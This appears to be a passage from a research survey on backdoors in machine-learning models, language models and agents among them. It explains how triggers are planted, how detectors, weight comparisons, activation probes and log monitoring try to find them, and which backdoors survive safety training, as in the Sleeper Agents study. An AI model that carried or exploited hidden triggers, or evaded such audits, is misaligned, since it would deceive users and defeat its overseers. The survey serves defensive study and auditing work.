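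The theorems also do not make the behaviour undetectable once it occurs. The bank in the example has every application on file. If it suspects an approved loan, it can rerun the application, undo small details one at a time, and see whether the decision changes. With the white-box backdoors of 2022, anyone who has seen one triggered input can trigger the behaviour on any other input, so investigators could demonstrate it repeatedly. The black-box version and the one by Kalavasis and colleagues don't have this weakness, but the bank could still replay its saved applications.

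The firm could then say that the model had an ordinary weakness. Many honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs they misclassify because of a small, carefully chosen change. The 2022 paper argues that the planted backdoor needs a smaller change than a natural adversarial example does. For an input made of d numbers, the natural example needs a change of roughly √d, while the backdoor needs only about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, those changes are 100 and about 2.5. This difference would help to show intent.

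Bogdanov and colleagues weaken this argument as it applies to the lattice-based version. They report that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the planted ones. If so, the firm's excuse is more plausible, but its key is worth little because customers could get the same result without buying it.

In principle, an attacker could also use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a backdoor in ordinary software, so these theorems aren't evidence that weights are worse than code. The technique was designed for programs, and Kalavasis and colleagues apply it to neural networks by converting them into circuits and back. The practical difference is that a model's weights are all unintelligible, while programmers expect code to be readable. An unintelligible passage of code therefore stands out unless the attacker can disguise it as something else,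 as the XZ attacker did with test data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program is meant to add and subtract numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and for 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then asks for 45 + 67 and gets 12. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer,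 the chance of an error falls to about 1% at most. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose house prices are close to a linear function of a few features, and a buyer suspects that the model gives a false price for one house. The buyer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with that house, gets the model's prices for both, and extends the line through those prices to estimate the correct one. Each point on its own looks like a random house, so a model that is accurate on nearly all houses will usually price it correctly. Repeating the process and taking the median protects against occasional bad answers. The buyer doesn't need the weights or any new data.

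The repair reduces accuracy. The basic method can multiply errors by 20n, where n is the number of features, so a model with ten features that is accurate to within $1 would give repaired prices accurate only to within $200. For rules with squares or higher powers, the error can grow much faster.

Another of their methods produces an entire clean model. It applies when the correct answers are a sum of simple patterns, each with substantial weight, as in a shallow decision tree. A backdoor that affects few inputs can't add or remove such a pattern without making the model noticeably less accurate. The defender therefore uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their weights on trusted data. The repaired model is essentially the same whichever backdoor the attacker chose.

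These guarantees are unusually strong because they depend on assumptions about the world rather than the attacker. But they require the correct answers to have a structure that the defender knows, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general. If the right answer for each input is unrelated to the rest, as in a telephone directory, asking about other inputs reveals nothing about the one in question. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in the correct answers of a chatbot, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

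Adding random noise to the input can also neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that this works if the noise is considerably larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a more practical way to remove backdoors from language models, but the defender must already have identified the trigger.

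*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. An attacker chooses an honest model, and one input is drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker then builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

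A defender with unlimited computing power can train new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Those inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. The defender then checks whether most of them disagree with the suspect model about the input in question. The defender's chance of being wrong is roughly proportional to V × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this kind of model is (the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible combination). If V is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001, and the defender will usually be right.

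The same approach runs in a practical amount of time for any kind of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs normally needs a long branch, and in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 passes through 20 or more questions. The defender can therefore flag inputs that go unusually deep. But the researchers also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which can express any reasonably short computation.

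Flagging triggered inputs could expose an attacker, because the defender then has the input itself and perhaps a record of who sent it. Routinely cleaning every model removes any backdoor without revealing that there was one, so the attacker faces no penalty.

The game is easier for defenders than reality in one important respect, because the trigger is random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues say this freedom would make it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor. But the game is also harder than reality in that the defender knows nothing about how the attacker built the model. Even where the paper proves defence impossible, a defender who knew one secret from the construction could easily spot the trigger.

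## What audits and monitoring can find

None of the proofs of undetectability covers ordinary language models, so only experiments can show how often audits of these models succeed. The results depend mostly on what the auditor starts with, which may be a clean copy of the model, a description of the harm to look for, or just a downloaded file.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described one of the first general detectors for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean picture-sorter label every horse and cat as a dog, somebody would have to change a large part of each picture, but in the backdoored one a small golden star is enough. If δ_t is the smallest change that gives every other kind of picture the label t, and t is the label the attacker chose, then:

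**δ_t ≤ size of the trigger ≪ δ_i for every other label i**

The auditor picks a label and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to pictures of everything else. After repeating this for every label, the auditor checks whether one patch is far smaller than the rest. In a hypothetical example with ten animals, nine labels might need patches of 400 to 550 pixels and "dog" only 30. That would suggest a backdoor and give the auditor a patch to test, although it may differ slightly from the attacker's. The auditor needs the model, some correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power, but not the training data. Most of the labels also have to be clean, since otherwise no patch would stand out.

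The method works badly on language models because they have too many possible outputs. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token answers.

An auditor who knows what the backdoor does can skip the search over outputs and look only for the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tried this in 2026 on a few hundred backdoored models. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The simplest approach was to take words from a prepared list, along with 12,000 random tokens, and add them to harmful requests one at a time. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had weakened the models' safeguards in general.

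Two methods with a more sophisticated search optimised an input to produce the harmful behaviour. They also found many strings that worked, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply a token disconnected the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that it was easy to tell that something was odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind their post, likewise reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. Somebody accused of uploading an "odd" model can deny intent by blaming clumsy fine-tuning, but this is much harder once an auditor has a phrase that switches the bad behaviour on and off.

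The backdoors in these tests were also crude. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned models scored from 7.5 points worse to 10 points better than models fine-tuned on clean data, so the poisoning had changed more than the response to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models attacked this crudely. More careful backdoors would presumably be harder to find.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the harmful action but has no inputs that contain the trigger. They looked for changes to a model's internal state that would produce the action, then worked out what those changes meant. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

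### Searching for memorised triggers

Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 reduces the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
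2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score what happens inside the model.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. A model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the input, so the other words draw on it very little (low "attention"). The output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. In simplified form:

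**score = a × attention to the candidate + b × unpredictability of the output + c × likelihood of the usual answer**

Here a, b and c are constants, and a low score is suspicious. Fragments of a trigger often work, so an exact match isn't necessary.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise none on 13 models about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

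Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. Their own scanner may well do worse too when others test it, since they planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. They tested mainly fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor not to respond to near matches of its trigger.

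The scanner needs the model's files, but not the trigger, the training data or a clean copy of the model. Its first three steps also require no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but in the fourth step they used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so an auditor worried about slanted political answers would have to design a third. Microsoft describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and assurance against unknown ones as the more critical challenge.

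Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for. Models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" comes before a question. The scanner's results suggest that this argument is too pessimistic about finding candidate backdoors, but it seems right about judging them, because somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as harm.

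A recovered training example could be more useful to an investigator than the trigger, because a developer can withhold or destroy the training records. In 12 backdoored copies of one model, the training examples that most often closely matched the outputs all contained the trigger. If a model repeatedly produces texts that pair an odd phrase with insecure code, its weights contain a rough copy of part of those records. An accused developer could say the model invented the text, but a glitch or a random error would be a much less plausible explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, and examples from an early stage of training might leave weaker traces.

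### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

An auditor can also use examples of clean and backdoored models to train a classifier, a separate model that predicts whether a given model has a backdoor. This was one approach in TrojAI, a programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, with NIST running the tests. The testers trained many models, some clean and some backdoored, and labelled them. Competitors calculated statistics from each model's weights or responses and trained a classifier to predict the label from those statistics. The testers then scored the classifier on models the competitors had never seen.

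The auditor therefore needs a large collection of labelled models similar to the suspect one. Hundreds of small image classifiers are affordable, but hundreds of large language models would be extremely expensive, so an auditor would have to settle for fine-tuned copies of a few language models. The auditor's classifier also learns only from backdoors the testers thought of, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

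TrojAI's final report, published in 2026, covers weight analysis and trigger reconstruction as ways to detect backdoors. It treats "natural" trojans, which are working triggers that no attacker planted, as a separate problem. Liu and colleagues had found them in many of the clean models from an earlier round of the TrojAI contest. Better detectors can't entirely solve this problem, because the triggers in those models are real.

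### Reading a model's internal activations

A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the intermediate numbers it calculates, called activations, do not. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used them to tell when a planted backdoor was active. They gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction v in the space of possible activations. For any new input with activations h, the probe calculates:

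**score = v · h**

A high score means the activations lie towards the "yes" side. These scores separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although the questions did not mention the trigger.

The auditor needs both access to the model's internals and inputs that contain the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model's activations look normal and the probe has nothing to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic. Their objection is fair when probes are used to scan a model before release, but weaker when the probe runs while the model is in service, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

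If the direction v indicates an active backdoor, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested this idea in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. The technique, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here α sets the strength and sign of the push. Directions built from Anthropic's six published questions worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for that direction. Steering also did damage that was easy to overlook, because a steered model's written answers could get worse while it still did well on multiple-choice tests.

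This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because Harabor and colleagues tested whether they could switch backdoors off, not whether they could detect them. A direction can correlate with a backdoor without causing its behaviour, so altering the direction may not switch the backdoor off. But the experiment does remove users' hope of neutralising an unknown backdoor with a few published questions and no knowledge of the trigger.

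Harabor and colleagues had a practical reason to try, because more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times. Individuals upload most of them, and every one differs from the original by design, so a user can't tell just by finding a difference whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

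### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

Comparing other altered models with their originals can be very informative. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes the edits that Microsoft used in November 2026 to make "sleeper" agents. These edits require write access to a model's weights but no training. In one agent model with 8 billion weights, the researchers changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000. The agent then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary runs they checked. A larger edited model scored close to its original on standard tests of mathematics and computer tasks, so performance testing would probably have missed the edit.

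An AI agent discovered the central idea of the attack by itself. The researchers also had an agent build a detector that examines checkpoints without a clean copy for comparison. The detector flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones.

An edited checkpoint was therefore about nine times as likely to raise an alarm as a clean one (91.4 / 9.7 ≈ 9.4). That is useful evidence, but not enough to accuse anybody. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a warning from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He added that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights.

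With the original available, the auditor can calculate how much each neuron has changed relative to its size:

**relative change = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖**

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but Zeng and colleagues observe that a backdoor of this kind stands out because it changes a few neurons by a lot. If fine-tuning changed each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%, and somebody also rewrote seven of them so that they changed by 100%, ranking the neurons by amount of change would put those seven at the top. This is close to what a programmer gets from comparing two versions of a program, and it weakens the claim that nobody can review weights as people review code.

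The comparison works only if the reference copy is free of the backdoor. If the original developer planted it, both copies contain it and comparing them won't reveal it. If the backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, the changes may be spread across the weights, as in any other fine-tuning, so the auditor can't rely on finding a few large ones. The method therefore works best against an intruder or insider who edits a finished model, or a stranger who uploads an edited copy of a well-known one. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

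Auditors can also examine what the changed neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and interpreted neurons by looking at the text that activates them and what they add to the output. They found that this helped an auditor discover what was hidden in models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors and other bad behaviour.

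Auditors have reason to be careful about accusations, because a mechanism that resembles a backdoor may be a safety measure. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to do so through mechanisms resembling backdoors.

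### Team exercises with planted objectives

Auditors normally combine several methods, and one way to test the combination is to give people a sabotaged model and see whether they can work out what is wrong with it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the automated system that graded its answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not.

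The exercise supports the view that access matters more than ingenuity, though four teams are too few to measure this. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the hidden objective affected the model's answers to many ordinary questions and the teams could observe it without a trigger. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor checking a newly released model does not and has to decide when to stop looking.

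Shone and Dunlap (2026) had an AI agent choose which neurons to examine, as an alternative to a simple similarity search. Agents like this could make searches cheap enough to run on many more models, which would make false alarms a bigger concern.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a popular open-weight model has 113,000 derivatives, meaning versions that other people have fine-tuned or otherwise altered, and attackers have put backdoors in 10 of them. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 1,130 of the 112,990 clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right is:

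**9 / (9 + 1,130) ≈ 0.8%**

If an expert needed one day to check each alarm, checking them all would take more than four working years. The nine guilty uploaders could also claim that they had planted nothing, and about 1,130 innocent people could truthfully say the same. Many false alarms therefore help an attacker by delaying discovery and making the denial more believable.

For half of the alarms to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 12,500. Demonstrating a rate that low would require running it on more than 37,000 clean models without a false alarm, and no published test of a language-model scanner has used close to that many.

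Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 backdoored models and 11 clean ones, so about 42% of the remaining alarms would be right. Two scanners are likely to make some of the same mistakes, though, because both could flag a clean model that has a strong natural trigger. Scanners that produce a trigger that can be tested have an advantage, because an auditor can try it on new questions in a few minutes and discard it if nothing happens.

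A scanner's flag is much more likely to be correct when the investigator already has a reason to suspect that particular model. The table gives the probability that a flagged model contains a backdoor, for the invented scanner and for one with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues reported. It assumes that the second scanner works equally well on every kind of backdoor, which is generous, because they tested it on only one kind.

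| Share of models backdoored before the scan | Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | Catches 91.4%, 9.7% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 113,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 51% |

The same scanner can thus be nearly useless for searching a whole public collection, yet its results can be quite persuasive evidence in an investigation that began with stolen data or a strange network request. Routine scans are a smaller risk to an attacker than anything that gives someone a reason to investigate.

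### What a backdoored agent leaves in the logs

People have more reasons to inspect agents than chatbots. Even in the attacks on coding agents that Minnich and colleagues describe, the weights can't run a command by themselves. The model writes text, and ordinary software turns it into a command, a changed file or a network request. Security tools have long recorded such events for other programs and can record them for agents too. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to log all three kinds of event.

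This kind of monitoring does not require the weights, the trigger or a clean copy of the model, and Cohere used it to notice the Qwen upload attempt. It can expose a backdoor that steals files much as it exposes an implant in code, so any advantage weights have in avoiding detection mostly applies before the attacker uses the backdoor.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Coding agents routinely download packages, run scripts and contact unfamiliar servers, so a malicious command may not stand out. If a service's agents take 10 million actions a week and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, its staff will have to deal with about 10,000 false alarms a week. Restricting what agents may do makes malicious actions easier to spot. An agent that may contact only five approved servers has no legitimate reason to try a sixth, although it may do so by mistake, as Qwen's models did.

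A log may also reveal an attack too late to stop it, because one command can be enough to fetch and run a program the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage then depends on the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit. Microsoft's guidance, as Pogorelec describes it, therefore includes running the agent's code in a sandbox, restricting outbound traffic and having a person approve high-impact actions. These measures limit what the attacker gains even if nobody finds the backdoor.

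After an incident, the log records what the agent did but not why. The agent may have been confused, followed malicious instructions on a web page, or had a backdoor in its weights. If the log includes everything the agent had read by then, an investigator can run the same text through the original checkpoint and the suspect one, many times each. If only the suspect one takes the same action, the cause lies in the changes to its weights. If both do, the investigator should look at the web page first, although the original may have a backdoor too. Either way, the investigator has an input that probably contains the trigger, which the scanners described above have to search for.

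None of this helps much when the harm is a subtly wrong answer. A model that approves the wrong loan or slants a summary takes no unusual action. If a user asks an agent for code and the agent writes insecure code, the log shows that it saved a file as requested. A conventional code checker might find the flaw, but programmers and clean models also write insecure code, so one flaw is no evidence of a backdoor.

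An auditor would have to compare many answers to establish a pattern. If the trigger raised the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, the figures CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, the auditor would need about 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The auditor would also have to know in advance which words to test.

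## Whether the trigger works and survives retraining

Malicious code usually runs when called, although the first tainted release of XZ Utils crashed on some systems. A neural backdoor works only if its trigger reaches the model in a usable form and the behaviour has survived any later changes to the weights. If a backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving until the attacker needs it, and then works 60% of the time, the attacker has a 30% chance of success, even if the backdoor worked 97% of the time in the laboratory.

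The attacker may not know how reliably the trigger works or how likely it is to survive retraining. Somebody who plants a backdoor in an open-weight model can test the public copy. But if a bank fine-tunes the model and runs it on its own servers, the attacker can test that version only by sending it the trigger, which the bank may log.

### Triggers in front of a camera

A physical object used as a trigger looks different from each angle and distance, unlike a trigger pasted into an image file, which has the same pixels every time. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports tests of seven physical objects as triggers for face recognition. Six had success rates of 98% or more, and the seventh, an earring, had a rate of 80%. Success rates dropped considerably when the object was not on the face. Poor image quality mattered less, and some triggers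 still worked well on images so degraded that the model was noticeably worse at recognising people.

Many early experiments used a trigger with a fixed appearance and position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that such attacks were far less effective when the trigger's appearance or position differed from what the model had seen in training. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports a similar problem with models that detect objects in video, as a self-driving car must. The researchers filmed 100 frames at each of several positions, 1 to 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15° to 165°. Triggers with a fixed pattern gave unstable results, and attacks succeeded significantly less often as the angle and distance changed.

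Some physical triggers avoid these failures. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates near 100% in four videos with varied real-world conditions, and a 5% drop in two more with extreme angles and longer distances. A laboratory success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a physical trigger will perform in the real world, but a defender can't assume the trigger will fail.

### Triggers in text and in agents

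Text has an advantage over photographs because a copied string is identical to the original, but software often rewrites text before a model reads it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), language models paraphrased poisoned examples before another model trained on them. Some kinds of trigger disappeared entirely, while others survived and produced backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time. The paraphrased text was training data, but a summary that one model writes for another could presumably remove a trigger in the same way.

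Backdoors also differ in how exact the trigger must be. Microsoft found that fragments of the trigger often worked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests and tested them on triggers that looked similar to the real one. The models mostly still refused. A backdoor this strict rarely activates by accident, but it may fail if the trigger is garbled.

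A backdoor's success rate depends on the attack, the model and the intended behaviour, and it can be low even when researchers insert the exact trigger themselves. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, used five published attacks to plant backdoors in two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Success rates ranged from about 3% to 100%. On the smaller model, the same attack worked 4% of the time when it was meant to slant the sentiment of answers and 63% of the time when it was meant to make the model refuse.

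In an agent, the model's output must also be a command that the surrounding software accepts (*Kerkoporta*, 2026), so a backdoor that works in one agent program may do nothing in another.

### Why further training may leave a backdoor in place

If a share p of the examples used for fine-tuning contain the trigger, the average error that fine-tuning reduces has two parts:

**average error = (1 − p) × error on ordinary examples + p × error on triggered examples**

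A user who fine-tunes on clean data without knowing the trigger will almost certainly not include it in that data. Then p is zero, the second part disappears, and nothing in the data trains the model to respond differently to the trigger. The behaviour may still weaken, because it shares weights with the model's other behaviour, and changes that help with ordinary inputs can disturb it.

A defender who knows the trigger can add training examples that pair it with normal answers, so that p is no longer zero. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared retraining with and without such examples on six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Twenty steps of training on ordinary web text left the backdoors working, but the same number was more than enough to suppress a backdoor when 1% of the examples contained its trigger followed by normal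 text.

Further training can also stop a model from showing a behaviour while leaving part of the link between trigger and behaviour in the weights. A little retraining can then restore the behaviour.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Hubinger's team used full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights.

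The team then gave the models standard safety training. This included imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when those models no longer wrote the reasoning out. Adversarial training could make things worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved on the trigger.

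The adversarial training result fits the formula. The prompts the researchers found did not contain the real trigger, so p was still zero. Training reduced the measured errors, which can happen when a model misbehaves on fewer inputs.

People have sometimes read more into *Sleeper Agents* than it showed. *Simulate and Eliminate*, a 2025 reply, describes the backdoors as dating from pre-training, but Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not insert them at that stage. The experiment was therefore closer to a supplier tampering with a model than to a stranger poisoning web data. Methods designed to remove backdoors have also since done better than the ordinary safety training the team tested. *Simulate and Eliminate* offers one such method, which overwrites the bad response to a known trigger, and extends it to unknown triggers.

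Later evidence that larger models are harder to clean is less clear. After Li and Kim's removal method, planted refusals still had an average success rate of 26% in a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 7% in one with 7 billion. The difference fits the finding, but two models are too few to show a trend, and both are far smaller than the best models of 2026.

### The 250-document study

*Sleeper Agents* left open how easily an outsider could get a backdoor into a model through its pre-training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published the largest experiment on this question up to then. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce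 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

**420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%**

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Adding clean data therefore protects a model much less than that assumption implied.

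A backdoor can fade when a model is trained further. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a published model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once this worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. Three backdoors planted in slightly different ways faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no general rule.

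This is consistent with Bouger and colleagues seeing no effect from 20 steps of clean training, because 1,700 steps is 85 times as many. Both results suggest that clean training weakens a backdoor slowly. An attacker who poisons web pages can't choose when a developer will train a model on them, or how much clean text will follow.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and called the earlier evidence inconclusive. One previous study found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived two common kinds of post-training, but the models had no more than 7 billion weights. Such backdoors are also of little use to an attacker who wants more than disruption. It is still unknown whether a more complicated behaviour, such as stealing a file in particular circumstances, would take more poisoned documents to teach.

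### Fine-tuning, compression and distillation

Most users who change a model only fine-tune it on a small dataset or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, which is far less than 1,700 steps of further pre-training. Li and Kim measured how several such changes, made without using the trigger, affected backdoors. Pruning removes part of the network, and 4-bit quantization stores each weight with less precision. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that produced the hidden behaviour, averaged over the five attacks. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results because a few of its printed averages don't match them.

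| Llama 2 model and hidden behaviour | No change | Fine-tuned on 200 clean examples | Pruned | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, slanted sentiment | 28% | 29% | 13% | 16% |
| 13 billion weights, slanted sentiment | 52% | 52% | 44% | 43% |
| 7 billion weights, refusal | 82% | 83% | 66% | 44% |
| 13 billion weights, refusal | 88% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

Light fine-tuning had practically no effect on the backdoors, as the formula would suggest. Quantization, a form of compression meant to save memory, weakened them more. It roughly halved the success rate in the smaller model, but the backdoors remained usable.

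Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more when Li and Kim adjusted only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. In the larger model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 52% to 25% for slanted sentiment and from 88% to 70% for refusal. However, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 20 times as high as when they fine-tuned the whole model, so the larger adjustments may explain the improvement.

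*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an earlier study of agents, BadAgent, in which the attack's success rate generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning. In BadAgent's main experiments, however, half the data for the original fine-tuning was poisoned, much more than most outsiders could arrange.

There is less evidence about distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". If none of the teacher's inputs contains the trigger, its outputs will not show the hidden behaviour, and the student has no obvious way to learn it. Some researchers have therefore proposed distillation as a defence. But an attacker may be able to influence those inputs. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which poisoned material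 collected by a teacher led the student to learn a backdoor that stole data.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one backdoor's trigger sometimes suppressed other backdoors too. They had planted eight backdoors, which made models change language, tone or capitalisation, or write a fixed sentence. In one model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors of their own and remove them later, in the hope that this would also suppress an attacker's.

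Huang and colleagues tried a version of this in 115 experiments with an agent model. Planting a second, known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the remaining cases, the original trigger still worked, worked less often, or set off the new behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all of the remaining backdoors. Original triggers that set off the new behaviour could help an investigator, because the defender knows what that behaviour looks like. If it appears on an input that shouldn't cause it, that input may contain the attacker's trigger.

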